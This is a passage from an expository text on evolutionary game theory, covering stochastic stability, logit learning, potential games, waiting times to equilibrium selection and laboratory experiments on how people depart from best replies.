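Players who always revise together may never reach an equilibrium, even in a potential game. Bosshard gives a family of examples. In the simplest, two players each choose 0, 1 or 2, and each loses an amount equal to the remainder when the sum of their numbers is divided by 3. If the remainder is 1, each player's best reply is to lower their number by 1, wrapping around from 0 to 2, which would bring the remainder to 0 if the other player didn't change. If both do so, the remainder becomes 2. Both then lower their numbers by 2, and the remainder returns to 1.

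Coucheney and colleagues found exactly which schedules avoid such traps when best replies are unique. Some player must sometimes revise alone. If we ignore that player, another must sometimes revise alone, and so on until no players are left. In a three-player game, for example, it is enough that player 1 sometimes revises alone, players 1 and 2 sometimes revise together, and all three sometimes revise together. Under any such schedule, best replies reach an equilibrium in every game with a potential.

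Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2016), in *On the convergence of logit-response to (strict) Nash equilibria*, prove a result that doesn't need a potential. If every player has some chance of being the only one to revise, then in every weakly acyclic game, only strict equilibria are stochastically stable under logit choice. To see why, take any tree rooted at an outcome that isn't a strict equilibrium. Weak acyclicity provides a path of best replies, by one player at a time, from that root to a strict equilibrium. Add the arrows of this path to the tree, and remove the old arrows out of the outcomes along it. The new arrows have no waste, while the arrow that left the strict equilibrium must have had some. The new tree, rooted at the strict equilibrium, therefore has less waste than the old one.

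The theorem guarantees an equilibrium but does not determine which one. In the three-player game, all-A and all-B are both strict equilibria, so the theorem is consistent with either being selected.

Alós-Ferrer and Netzer also correct a mistake in their 2010 paper, which claimed convergence to equilibrium in a class of games that includes every exact potential game. In a counterexample by Coucheney and colleagues, two players each get 1 unless both choose B, which gives both 0. When both choose A, each is indifferent, so if they revise together, both may pick B. If each period is equally likely to let player 1, player 2 or both revise, the share of time that both play B tends to 1/33 as the noise vanishes, although either player would do better by switching to A. The claim holds if all pure equilibria are strict.

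### Three strategies without a potential

With two strategies, a large population has only one path between the equilibria, but with three it has many, and the most likely one may be hard to find. Sandholm and Staudigl (2016), in *Large deviations and stochastic stability in the small noise double limit*, solve this problem for logit choice in a class of three-strategy coordination games with an equilibrium in which all three strategies are used. They let the noise vanish first and then let the population grow, which replaces the search over sequences of individual mistakes with a search over continuous paths.

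If a game has a potential, the path of least resistance between two equilibria uses only their two strategies. Without a potential, that path may also use other strategies. Suppose players meet random opponents and receive these payoffs.

| | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player plays 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Player plays 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Player plays 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

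This game has no exact potential, since Monderer and Shapley's test gives a sum of −3 for one of its cycles. The resistance of going from all-1 to all-2 is the sum of the losses of the players who switch, divided by the size of the population.

On the direct path, the first player to switch from 1 to 2 loses 3. The loss falls steadily to zero when 60 percent have switched, so the total loss is ½ × 3 × 0.6 = 0.9. The first player to switch from 1 to 3 loses only 2, because strategy 3 earns 1 against strategy 1. That loss reaches zero when 40 percent have switched, for a total of 0.4. By symmetry, going from all-3 to all-2 adds another 0.4, so the total loss on the path through all-3 is 0.8.

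But the population needn't reach all-3. When 60 percent play 1 and 40 percent play 3, both strategies earn 1.8 and strategy 2 earns 0.4. A player who switches to 2 loses 1.4, less than half the 3 lost by the first player on the direct path. If more players switch to 2 while strategies 1 and 3 keep earning the same payoff, the loss falls to zero at the mixed equilibrium, where a third of the population plays each strategy. The losses on this part of the path add up to ½ × 1.4 × 1/3 = 0.23, and from the mixed equilibrium best replies can lead to all-2.

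| Path from all-1 to all-2 | Resistance per player |
|---|---|
| Direct | 0.90 |
| Through all-3 | 0.80 |
| Towards all-3, then through the mixed equilibrium | 0.63 |

If every mismatch gave a payoff of 0.5 instead, the game would have a potential, the direct path would cost 0.625, and the path through the mixed equilibrium would cost 0.833. In a potential game, each player who leaves strategy 1 while it is the best reply loses as much as the potential falls. The cost of reaching a point therefore doesn't depend on the order in which players take up the other strategies, and the lowest-cost path is the one along which the potential falls least. Without a potential, the order matters, and in the original game the cost is lower if players take up strategy 3 before strategy 2.

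With uniform mistakes, the population wouldn't move inward in the original game, because the direct path takes mistakes by 60 percent of players, whereas reaching the mixed equilibrium requires two thirds to leave strategy 1. The payoffs treat the three strategies symmetrically, so all three equilibria are stochastically stable, and the detour doesn't affect which equilibrium logit choice selects in this game.

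Sandholm and Staudigl find that even without a potential, the population's most likely way of leaving a basin is along an edge, where only two strategies are in use. Only a transition to a particular other equilibrium may involve more than two. They contrast this with models in which players imitate one another and rarely make mistakes, where the population almost never uses more than two strategies at once.

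### Games close to a potential game

Many games fail Monderer and Shapley's test only by a little. Candogan and colleagues measure how far a game is from a potential game by comparing what players gain from switching alone. If δ is the largest difference between any such gain in the two games, and h is the number of outcomes, they prove the following:

- Players who improve one at a time end up among outcomes where nobody can gain more than δh by switching alone.
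- Under log-linear learning, every stochastically stable outcome has a potential within 4δ(h − 1) of the highest.
- At noise level τ, each outcome's long-run share differs from the potential game's formula by at most (e^x − 1)/(e^x + 1), where x = 2δ(h − 1)/τ.

To prove this for improvements, suppose the players never settle. Some sequence of improvements must then form a loop. The gains from the same moves in the potential game sum to zero. Each gain differs by at most δ between the two games, and a loop has at most h steps, so the gains in the real game sum to at most δh. Since they are all positive, none can be larger than δh.

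In an example by Candogan and colleagues, two people can each work, shirk at the office or shirk at home. If both work, both get 90. If only one works, both get 48 when the other shirks at home and −12 when the other shirks at the office. If they shirk in different places, both get 24. If they shirk in the same place, the row player gets 1 and the column player gets −1. Replacing these last payoffs with zeros gives a potential game with δ = 1. With nine outcomes and this δ, log-linear learning can select only outcomes with a potential of at least 90 − 32 = 58. The next highest potential is 48, so it selects the outcome where both work.

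The bounds are much weaker when payoffs are closer together or there are more players. With ten players and two strategies each, there are 1,024 outcomes, and δ would have to be below about a ten-thousandth of the noise level to guarantee that every long-run share is within 10 percentage points of the formula. For a fixed δ, the guarantee for the shares also becomes useless as the noise vanishes, because x grows without limit. These are worst-case bounds, so the formula may be far more accurate in practice, but we can't use the theorem to determine when it is.

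Candogan and colleagues can find the nearest potential game to any game by solving a convex optimisation problem, which computers handle well, but that game may be too far from the original to help. In their two-player game with θ = −0.1, players' improving moves cycle forever. The gains around the cycle sum to 4.1, so the distance δ to the nearest potential game is 4.1/4 = 1.025. The theorem then guarantees only that players end up where nobody can gain more than 4.1. No player can gain more than 2 anywhere in the game, so the guarantee excludes no outcome.

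### Selecting something that isn't an equilibrium

The tree method ranks the recurrent classes of learning without mistakes, whether or not those classes are equilibria. Kandori, Mailath and Rob's 1993 paper includes games whose only symmetric equilibrium is mixed, and in these games the outcome depends on how fast players adjust. Suppose ten players each choose between two strategies, and each player's payoff is the share of the other nine who chose differently. In the mixed equilibrium, every player picks each strategy with probability one half.

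If one player revises at a time, players move from the more popular strategy to the less popular one until five players use each. Nobody then wants to switch, because a player who did would share a strategy with five others instead of four. This split is the only state where learning can settle, and it is as close to the mixed equilibrium as ten players can get.

If everyone revises in every period, a population at all-1 moves to all-2, then back to all-1, and keeps alternating. The five-five split is still a rest point, but a single mistake there leaves four players on one strategy and six on the other. The six then all switch, which starts the cycle. The cycle ends only if exactly five players make mistakes in the same period. It therefore has a stochastic potential of 1, while the five-five split has 5, so only the cycle is stochastically stable. Players earn nothing in the cycle, while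 each would earn 5/9 at the five-five split.

This game has an exact potential, which is highest at the even split and lowest at all-1 and all-2. Fast revision therefore makes the population spend nearly all its time where the potential is lowest. Logit choice gives the same result if everyone always revises together. If each player sometimes revises alone, the swings between all-1 and all-2 no longer form a recurrent class, and both choice rules select the even split.

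Slower revision doesn't help when a game has no pure equilibrium. In Candogan and colleagues' game with θ = −0.1, the cycle of improvements puts all four outcomes in a single recurrent class, so there is nothing to select. When the players are equally likely to revise, the share of time they spend at each outcome approaches a quarter as the noise vanishes.

These shares don't match the game's mixed equilibrium either. Both players choose A half the time in the cycle, but in equilibrium the row player chooses it two thirds of the time and the column player 1/11 of the time. Both also earn more in the cycle than in equilibrium, 0.225 instead of 0 for the row player and 0.75 instead of 0.67 for the column player.

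Learning can also select a cycle over a strict equilibrium. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer's note gives an example, shown here with one choice of values for its two free parameters.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0.4 |
| Row plays B | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Row plays C | 0, 0 | −1, 0 | 1, 0.2 |

Both players choosing C is the only strict equilibrium. As long as neither chooses C, each player is indifferent between A and B, so play drifts among four outcomes, all of them equilibria. The least wasteful way to leave this group is for the column player to try C while the row player is on A, which wastes 0.6. The least wasteful way to leave the strict equilibrium is for the column player to try B, which wastes 0.2. Logit choice therefore selects the group of four whenever each player sometimes revises alone. If the column player's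 payoff at the strict equilibrium were above 0.6, leaving it would waste more than leaving the group, and logit choice would select the strict equilibrium, although the game still wouldn't be weakly acyclic.

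## How long selection takes, and which limit is taken first

The stationary distribution gives the share of time a population spends at each equilibrium, but not how long the population takes to get there. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) calculated some waiting times for an example in which two players each get 2 if they match on one strategy, 1 if they match on the other, and 0 if they mismatch. Everyone revises their strategy every period and makes a mistake with probability 0.1. The table shows how long each equilibrium lasts on average.

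| Players | Unselected equilibrium | Selected equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78 periods | about 110,000 periods |
| 40 | 54,000 periods | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ periods |

With ten players, it takes four mistakes to upset the unselected equilibrium and seven to upset the selected one. The same numbers apply to the running example when everyone revises at once, so its waiting times are also 78 and 110,000 periods. The 78 is the reciprocal of the 1.28 percent chance that at least four of ten players err in the same period. With 40 players, the running example needs 16 and 25 mistakes, and all-1 lasts about 1.7 million periods.

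Rarer mistakes make selection sharper but also slower. With ten players in the running example, the wait at all-1 rises from 78 periods to about 500,000 if the mistake rate falls to 1 percent, and to 4.8 billion if it falls to 0.1 percent.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob therefore doubted that their result describes large groups. Weidenholzer recounts their example of the QWERTY keyboard, which many people consider inefficient but which has so many users that independent mistakes are very unlikely to replace it within any reasonable time. In such cases, the equilibrium people are at depends on history.

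### Learning from neighbours

Ellison (1993) found in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that the waiting time depends on how players meet. History largely determines play in large populations where everyone can meet everyone, but selection may be fast enough to matter when people interact only with a few neighbours.

Suppose a hundred players in the running example all revise in every period and make mistakes 1 percent of the time. If everyone plays everyone, leaving all-1 takes 40 simultaneous mistakes, and the average wait is about 10⁵² periods. If the players instead stand in a circle and play only their two neighbors, two adjacent mistakes are enough, because strategy 2 then spreads by one player on each side in every period. Such a pair appears about once every 100 periods, and strategy 2 then covers the circle in 49 more periods.

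A bigger circle doesn't lengthen the wait, because it has more places where a pair can appear. After t periods, a given player has switched if, for some s up to t, a pair appeared s periods ago within a distance of about s. There are about t² such combinations of time and place, and a pair appears at each with probability ε², so a typical player switches after about 1/ε periods, which is 100 here.

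Neighbourhood size matters more. If each player has k neighbours on each side, Weidenholzer's bound on the wait grows like (1/ε)^k as ε goes to zero, so larger neighbourhoods weaken the guarantee.

### Radius and coradius

Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction*, connects selection with speed. The radius R of an equilibrium is the smallest number of mistakes that takes the population out of its basin of attraction. The coradius CR is the number of mistakes needed to reach that basin from the state where reaching it is hardest. The theorem has two parts:

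- If R is greater than CR, the equilibrium is the only stochastically stable state.
- The expected wait to reach it, from any starting point, then grows no faster than (1/ε)^CR as ε goes to zero.

Each stay in the basin lasts on the order of (1/ε)^R periods, and each absence lasts at most on the order of (1/ε)^CR. The share of time spent outside the basin is therefore at most on the order of ε^(R − CR), which goes to zero.

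In the marriage game with 120 men and 120 women, leaving joint ownership takes 45 mistakes, and reaching it from either of the other norms takes 30. Because 45 exceeds 30, joint ownership is stochastically stable. This comparison replaces checking nine trees, and it also shows that the expected wait to reach joint ownership is at most of order (1/ε)³⁰.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose there are three equilibria, and moving from A to C takes two mistakes, from C to A one, from B to A three, and every other transition ten. The smallest tree rooted at A has four mistakes, compared with five for C and eleven for B, so A is stochastically stable. But its radius is 2 and its coradius is 3, so the theorem doesn't apply. It compares the easiest way out of A, which leads to C, with the easiest way in from B, the equilibrium from which A is hardest to reach.

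A population can move faster if it can rest on the way. Weidenholzer repeats Ellison's example of a mouse that evolves into a bat through two mutations. If a mouse with a flap of skin can't survive, both mutations must happen together, which takes about 10,000 generations if each has a probability of 1 percent. If it can survive, the mutations can happen one after the other, which takes about 200 generations. Ellison's modified coradius accounts for this by subtracting the radius of each resting place along the path. The theorem still holds if the modified coradius replaces the coradius.

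The square grid from Blume's model shows how large the difference can be. In the running example, a player with four neighbours prefers strategy 2 if at least two of them use it. Suppose everyone plays 1, one player revises at a time, and two players diagonal to each other choose 2 by mistake. The two players who neighbour both can then switch, which forms a square block that lasts. If a player beside the block later makes a mistake, the next player along that side has two neighbours on 2 and can switch too. Strategy 2 can cover a grid of any size this way, with at most two mistakes at any step. The modified coradius of all-2 is therefore 2, although the total number of mistakes is much larger. If the grid wraps around so that it has no edges, the radius of all-2 grows with the grid, because a patch of players on 1 survives only if it stretches all the way round.

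Even a switching cost can speed up selection. Suppose one of the ten players revises at a time and changes strategy only for a gain of more than 2. Then players switch only by mistake when three, four or five of them use strategy 2. Leaving all-1 takes three mistakes in quick succession instead of four, because the remaining mistakes can come one at a time, with long gaps between them. Leaving all-2 takes five instead of six, so all-2 is still selected.

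Norman restates the theorem for mistake rates that differ between states, using the probabilities of the most likely paths.

### Noise that stays above zero

Gabriel Kreindler and Peyton Young showed in 2013 that selection can be fast even when everyone plays everyone, if mistakes are uncommon but not vanishingly rare. The running example illustrates this with logit choice and a large population.

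Suppose everyone starts on strategy 1. With a noise level of 1, mistakes lead 1.8 percent of those who revise to choose strategy 2. This makes strategy 2 slightly more attractive to others, but its share settles at about 2 percent, and a large population can then leave only through a very unlikely run of mistakes. With a noise level of 1.5, the share of revisers choosing strategy 2 starts at 6.5 percent, and the share of the population playing it keeps growing. Growth is slowest when 18 percent of the population play strategy 2, but even then 18.7 percent of those who revise choose it. A majority plays strategy 2 after each player has revised about 22 times on average, and its share ends up near 98 percent. This time is almost the same in any large population, because it depends on average behaviour rather than on an unlikely run of mistakes.

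The change happens at a noise level of about 1.45, where players at all-1 make mistakes 6 percent of the time. The required mistake rate is higher when the two equilibria are more evenly matched. For example, it is about 11 percent if a player loses 5 by leaving all-1 and 5.1 by leaving all-2. Fast selection therefore requires either a clear payoff difference or players who make mistakes often.

Analysis at a fixed noise level also requires a different notion of stability. Azomahou and Opolot (2014), in *Epsilon-stability and the speed of learning in network games*, call an outcome epsilon-stable if it has the largest long-run share under a given model of mistakes. In the earlier example, where players make mistakes five times as often near all-2, all-1 is epsilon-stable when the mistake rate near all-1 is 1 percent, even though all-2 is stochastically stable.

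### Waiting times under log-linear learning

The formula for log-linear learning gives exact shares at any noise level, but the population can take a long time to reach them. *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (2010) studies the mixing time, the number of revisions after which the starting point hardly matters. In two-player coordination games, the mixing time grows like exp(δ/τ), where τ is the noise level and δ is the smallest difference in potential between outcomes that are one switch apart. In the running example, δ is 4.

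| Noise level | Long-run share at all-2 | Revisions to get from all-1 to all-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.1% | 18 |
| 1 | 87.7% | 112 |
| 0.5 | 98.2% | about 6,000 |
| 0.25 | 99.97% | about 18 million |

With ten players, the potential drops by 9.3 between all-1 and the boundary of its basin, so at low noise the wait grows like exp(9.3/τ). The drop is roughly proportional to the number of players, so the wait grows exponentially with that number.

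*Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (2011) argues that the stationary distribution loses its appeal as a prediction when the mixing time is this long. It instead studies metastable distributions, which describe play for a long time before it jumps to a different pattern. In a large population at noise level 1, for example, a state with about 2 percent of players using strategy 2 would last a very long time.

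Not every game has long waits. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012) finds that mixing is fast when noise is high enough. It also finds that the mixing time stays bounded as noise falls in games where every player has a dominant strategy. Each player's best choice in these games doesn't depend on what the others do, so play doesn't get stuck.

The shape of the network also affects how long selection takes. On a circle where a mismatch with one neighbour costs δ and neither strategy is risk-dominant, the same paper shows that mixing takes at least on the order of exp(2δ/τ). Here 2δ is the loss of a single player who differs from both neighbours. After that, the players at the edge of the new group are indifferent, so the group can grow or shrink without further losses. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (2026) notes that connectivity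 doesn't affect the limit of log-linear learning as players become fully rational, but does affect how quickly play converges.

Maddux and colleagues proved the first bound on the waiting time for potential games in general. Their target is an expected potential within ε of the maximum. Payoffs and the potential lie between 0 and 1, and each of the N players has A actions, with A at least 4. If Δ is the gap between the highest potential and the next highest, the number of revisions they guarantee to be enough is roughly

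N² × A⁵ × exp(4β), where β is about ln(A^N/ε)/max(ε, Δ).

Here β is 1/τ, so the bound fixes the noise level as well as the time. Suppose five players have four actions each, Δ and ε are both 0.2, and only one outcome has a potential within 0.1 of the highest. The full formula then gives about 10⁹⁰ revisions, although the game has only 1,024 outcomes. Adding a sixth player multiplies the bound by more than 10¹², and giving each of the five players a fifth action multiplies it by about 10¹⁰.

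This bound holds for every game of this size, so a particular game may be far quicker. Maddux and colleagues consider exponential growth in N unavoidable in general because maximising a potential is NP-complete. NP-completeness alone doesn't prove that, although the waits above show that log-linear learning can be exponentially slow. Maddux and colleagues also give a bound that is polynomial in N for games where only the number of players choosing each action matters. The running example has this property, but its potential at all-2 is three times the number of players. To fit the potential between 0 and 1, we have to divide the payoffs by a number that grows with the population, so a fixed noise level in the original game means a growing β in the rescaled one.

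Reaching some equilibrium is easier than reaching the one with the highest potential, but the learning rule still affects how long it takes. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (2026) shows that follow the regularized leader, a standard rule that responds to accumulated payoffs, can be exponentially slower in potential games than the closely related mirror descent.

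### Learning by imitation

*Muddling Through* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1994) shortens the time selection takes by making learning noisy. From time to time, a player compares a recent payoff, plus a random shock, with a fixed aspiration level. If the sum falls short, the player abandons their strategy and copies a randomly chosen member of the population. With a small probability λ, the player mistakenly adopts the strategy that this person isn't using.

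Suppose the ten players in the running example learn this way, and the chance of abandoning a strategy falls linearly from 90 percent at a payoff of 0 to 10 percent at a payoff of 8. If one player at all-1 switches to 2 by mistake, the others may copy that player even though strategy 2 earns less. About 3.6 percent of such mistakes lead to all-2, so the switch takes about 28 mistakes on average, and they can be far apart in time. If mistakes become ten times rarer, the wait becomes ten times longer. If players instead chose best replies, the switch would need four simultaneous mistakes, and the wait would become 10,000 times longer.

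Noisy learning can also change which equilibrium is selected. Suppose the aspiration level is 4 and the shocks are normally distributed with a small variance σ². Players earn 8 at all-1 and 6 at all-2. A player abandons a strategy that earns u > 4 with a probability of about exp(−(u − 4)²/(2σ²)). A move towards all-2 requires a player to abandon strategy 1, and a move back requires a player to abandon strategy 2. The chances of copying the right person are the same in both directions, so they cancel. Adding up the exponents along the line gives 1.33/σ² per player for strategy 1 and 0.67/σ² for strategy 2, so a large population ends up at all-1.

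Weidenholzer describes another route to the payoff-dominant equilibrium, found by Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo. Players meet random opponents and copy the strategy that did better. In the running example, if two players at all-2 choose 1 by mistake and happen to meet each other, they earn 8 while everyone else earns 6, so the others copy them. Two mistakes can't move the players away from all-1 in the same way, because players on 2 earn at most 6 and most of the others earn 8. With ten players who copy the strategy with the higher average payoff, leaving all-1 takes four mistakes.

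### Which limit comes first

Stochastic stability usually keeps the population fixed and lets mistakes become rare. Binmore and Samuelson let the population grow first. In the example with straight-line abandonment, ten players spend about 63 percent of their time at all-2 and 37 percent at all-1 as mistakes vanish. Neither share goes to zero, because a single mistake can start a move in either direction. The share of time spent at one equilibrium approaches 100 percent only as the population grows. Binmore and Samuelson note that in games with two strict equilibria, like this one, the order of the two limits doesn't affect which equilibrium is selected.

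The order of the limits does matter in games where players want to differ. An example is the game from the previous section in which a player's payoff is the share of the others who chose differently. Players imitate as above, and their chance of abandoning a strategy falls from 90 percent at a payoff of 0 to 10 percent at a payoff of 1. The table shows the share of time that both strategies are in use.

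| Mistake rate | 10 players | 20 players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 66% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 16% | 96% |
| 0.001% | 2% | 72% |

Imitators can't copy a strategy that nobody uses, so a strategy that dies out by chance stays extinct until somebody makes a mistake. As mistakes become rarer in a population of fixed size, the population therefore spends nearly all its time with everyone playing the same strategy and earning nothing. Extinction takes a much longer run of bad luck in a larger population, so if the population grows while the mistake rate stays fixed, it spends nearly all its time near an even split. Binmore and Samuelson prefer to take the large-population limit first because they don't want the result to depend on a strategy having died out by chance.

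Sandholm proves that the order of the limits doesn't matter for noisy best replies when there are two strategies. A player who chooses a best reply can switch to a strategy nobody else is using. If everyone in this game is on strategy 1, the next player to revise switches to 2 without making a mistake, so the population can't get stuck on 1.

The proof uses the step-by-step sum behind the ordinal potential I(x) from the section on choice rules. Lower noise turns the choice probabilities in the sum into resistances, and a larger population turns the sum into an integral. Neither change affects the other, so taking the limits in either order gives I(x). The number of players available to make each move changes the result by at most η × ln 2, where η is the noise level, for any population size. This effect therefore vanishes as the noise goes to zero. Sandholm also shows that the result is the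 same if both limits are taken together, at any relative speed.

The two orders of limits still involve very different waiting times. At noise level 1.5 in the running example, a large population leaves all-1 after a few dozen revisions per player, however large it is. In a population of fixed size, each reduction in noise makes the wait longer. Binmore and Samuelson think the large-population limit is usually more relevant in economics. Sandholm broadly agrees, but adds that the best choice may depend on the application and isn't always obvious.

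## How people depart from best replies in experiments

Laboratory experiments can show whether people's departures from best replies look more like uniform mistakes, logit choice or deliberate deviations, but the sessions are too short to show which equilibrium a population selects in the long run.

### Two groups with different favourites

Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, compared these rules in a coordination game with 20 players and 200 rounds. Each player chose a or b. A player's payoff was the share of the other 19 players who chose the same action, times a multiplier that depended on the action and the player's group. In the first of three games, the multipliers were 57 for a and 43 for b for the 11 members of group A, and 33 for a and 67 for b for the nine members of group B.

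Each game has three equilibria: all-a, all-b, and a split state where each group uses its favourite action. The split state gives everyone a lower payoff than all-a. In the first game, A players get 30 instead of 57 and B players get 28 instead of 33.

Lim and Neary ran four sessions of each game, with 240 students in all. Every student revised their action in every round, knowing only their own last payoff and how many people had just chosen each action. About 92 percent of choices were best replies to the previous round. The other 8 percent were enough to move every session from one basin of attraction to another at least five times, and one session 27 times.

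The table shows how often each group departed from its best reply.

| Game | Best reply is a: group A | Best reply is a: group B | Best reply is b: group A | Best reply is b: group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 9.4% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 18.4% | 78.6% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 34.8% | 12.6% | 1.5% |

In all six comparisons, the group that disliked the best reply departed from it more often. (The 78.6 percent is probably based on few choices, because play in the second game settled at all-a, where b is nobody's best reply.) Uniform mistakes can't explain this pattern, but deliberate departures can. Some players also said in exit surveys that they departed to signal their unhappiness.

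A player who departed from a best reply in one round did so again in the next about half the time, while a player who had just chosen a best reply departed in the next round 3 to 4 percent of the time. Some of this persistence may be due to inattention, because the software repeated the previous choice of anyone who ran out of time.

The theory usually assumes that mistakes are independent, but persistent departures from best replies can change which equilibrium learning selects. Suppose three of the ten players in the running example always play 1, hoping that others will follow, and the other seven revise one at a time and make uniform mistakes. Leaving all-1 still takes four mistakes. When the other seven all play 2, however, three mistakes are enough to bring them back to 1, so learning selects all-1.

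### Cost or preference

Lim and Neary conclude that their data don't fit logit choice. Under logit choice, departures should become rarer as the payoff to the best reply rises, and more common as the payoff to the alternative rises. In a regression on all sessions combined, they found the first effect but not the second, and no single session showed both.

This is weak evidence against logit choice. In this game, when a is a player's best reply, each additional person who chooses a raises the payoff from a and lowers the payoff from b. The regression can separate the effects of the two payoffs only by comparing different groups or different best replies, and these differ in other ways too.

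The group differences also fit logit choice to some extent. At all-a in the first game, an A player loses 57 points by leaving and a B player loses only 33, so logit choice also predicts that B players leave more often. The split state would be a better test. Everyone there already uses their favourite action, but an A player loses only about 10 points by leaving, compared with 43 at all-b, so logit choice predicts many more departures by A players at the split state than at all-b. The table doesn't allow this test because its rates combine the split state with other states.

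Lim and Neary's data rule out a strict version of deliberate departures, in which players never abandon their favourite action when it is a best reply. Under that rule nobody would leave the split state, so populations should have spent much of their time there, but none did. When players' favourite action was their best reply, they still abandoned it between 1 and 9 percent of the time. Naidu and colleagues' looser rule allows B players to leave the split state, because they would earn more at all-a.

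### Players on a circle

Mäs and Helbing (2020), in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, report two experiments in Zurich that Michael Mäs and Heinrich Nax had analysed in 2016. Groups of 20 played for 150 rounds on a circle, with two types of player alternating around it. Each player chose red or blue and earned 1 for each of four neighbours who chose the same colour, plus a bonus for choosing their own type's colour. The bonus was 1 in some sessions and 3 in others. Players saw only their neighbours' last choices.

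About 96 percent of choices were best replies. Mäs and Helbing fitted logit choice to the data and estimated a noise level of about 0.67. At that noise level, a player departs from the best reply 18 percent of the time when doing so lowers their payoff by 1, 1.1 percent when it lowers it by 3 and 0.06 percent when it lowers it by 5. The observed choices followed this curve, which is the clearest evidence in these experiments that people depart less often when they lose more by departing.

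Mäs and Nax also found some evidence of intention, with significantly fewer departures when the best reply was the player's preferred option, according to *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017). Part of this difference would arise under logit choice anyway. With a bonus of 1, a player can lose up to 5 by departing when the best reply is their own colour, but at most 3 when it is the other colour. A fair test has to compare departures with equal losses.

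In the first Zurich experiment, each player's neighbours were the two nearest people on each side, so two were of their own type. If everyone uses their own colour, a player with a bonus of 1 earns 3 by staying and 2 by switching. Suppose two players of the same type, with one person between them, switch by mistake. Each now has three neighbours using the new colour and earns more by keeping it. The next player of their type on either side also has three such neighbours and earns more by switching, so the new colour can spread around the whole circle. With a bonus of 3, the same two players would switch back.

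The results matched this prediction. In all three sessions with a bonus of 1, the whole group quickly settled on one colour and stayed with it. In all three with a bonus of 3, players kept to their own colours for the full 150 rounds. If players had always chosen best replies, without mistakes, both kinds of session would have stayed at the starting pattern.

These results support counting mistakes, but they don't favour one choice rule over another. When the bonus is 1, deliberate departures could start the same spread, because even the type whose colour loses earns 4 instead of 3 once everyone coordinates. When the bonus is 3, that type would lose from coordination, earning 4 instead of 5. The experiment also doesn't test risk dominance, because the two colours are equally good.

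### When best replies go round in circles

In the second Zurich experiment, all four of a player's neighbours were of the other type. If everyone starts with their own colour, nobody matches, so everyone's best reply is to switch. After they all switch, there are still no matches. Logit choice with the fitted noise level predicted that groups with a bonus of 1 would keep swapping colours for the whole session.

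Instead, all three groups quickly settled on one colour. With a bonus of 3, the model predicted repeated returns to swapping, but the four groups swapped only briefly before they coordinated. Mäs and Helbing had expected the swapping to end quickly, because a player who sees the neighbours change colour every round has no reason to assume that they will repeat their last choice. In one of the four groups, a departure from best reply later broke the common colour into segments.

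A model can fit nearly every individual choice and still predict the wrong group outcome if people depart systematically from best replies in the states that determine that outcome. These departures are a reason to doubt that people would stay in the cycles that some models produce when everyone revises at once, such as the one where players who want to differ from each other all switch strategies together and earn nothing.

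Lim and Neary describe a related experiment by Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, in which players could revise their strategies continuously. The game was hawk-dove, where each player wants to do the opposite of their opponent. Play in a single population approached the mixed equilibrium, but with two populations, each settled on a different strategy.

### Costs and intentions together

Later experiments suggest that both payoff losses and preferences affect how people depart from best replies. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* (2018) reports that departures in coordination games depended on payoffs and also showed an intentional bias. In *Building Stable Conventions*, Newton (2018) concludes that this work and the two 2016 studies support a model of best replies with partly intentional departures. He adds that experiments on other games have found imitation as well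 as best replies.

Deliberate departures can select a different equilibrium if they are also less likely when they lose more payoff. In the three-contract game from the section on mistake rates, the employers' favourite pays workers 5 and employers 60, and the middle contract pays them 12 and 20. Deliberate departures select the employers' favourite if their probability doesn't depend on the payoff lost. If each departure's resistance instead equals the payoff lost, they select the middle contract, because it is much harder to leave than the employers' favourite. To end the employers' favourite, 75 percent of workers must hold out for the middle contract, losing 5 each, or 3.75 per worker in the group. To move from the middle contract to the employers' favourite, 71 percent of employers must hold out, losing 20 each, or 14.1 per employer in the group.

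*Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* proves more generally that intentional logit choice selects the egalitarian bargaining solution, which in this game is the contract that gives the worse-off side the most. The experimental evidence for this rule therefore generally favours a different bargain from those selected by uniform mistakes or by equally likely deliberate departures, although uniform mistakes select the same contract in this game.

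### How much noise

*Epidemic Population Games And Perturbed Best Response Dynamics* (2024) reports that McKelvey and Palfrey tested a quantal response equilibrium, in which players use logit choice and correctly anticipate that others do the same. This equilibrium predicted choices better than Nash equilibrium in a range of experiments, but the noise level that fitted best varied between experiments. In another study, one of the few laboratory tests of a potential function, the experimenters added a cost term to a coordination game's potential function. The equilibrium with the highest value of the new function also predicted choices better than Nash equilibrium.

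One reason for the variation may be that people judge payoffs more precisely in some settings than in others. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, Frydman and Nunnari (2025) drew the payoffs of coordination games from either a narrow or a wide range. Players coordinated more often when the range was narrow, and Frydman and Nunnari attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to cognitive noise. A noise level estimated in one experiment may therefore not apply to the same game in another setting.

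Noise can also change while people play. Lim and Neary found that departures from best replies became rarer over the 200 rounds of their experiment, even after controlling for payoffs. The usual models keep noise constant, but fading noise can change where a population ends up.

### Selection in the laboratory

Lim and Neary's three games do have different long-run predictions, but their sessions can't test them.

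| Game | Uniform mistakes | Logit choice | Where play settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All-b | All-b | All-b |
| 2 | All-a | All-a | All-a |
| 3 | All-a | All-b | All-a |

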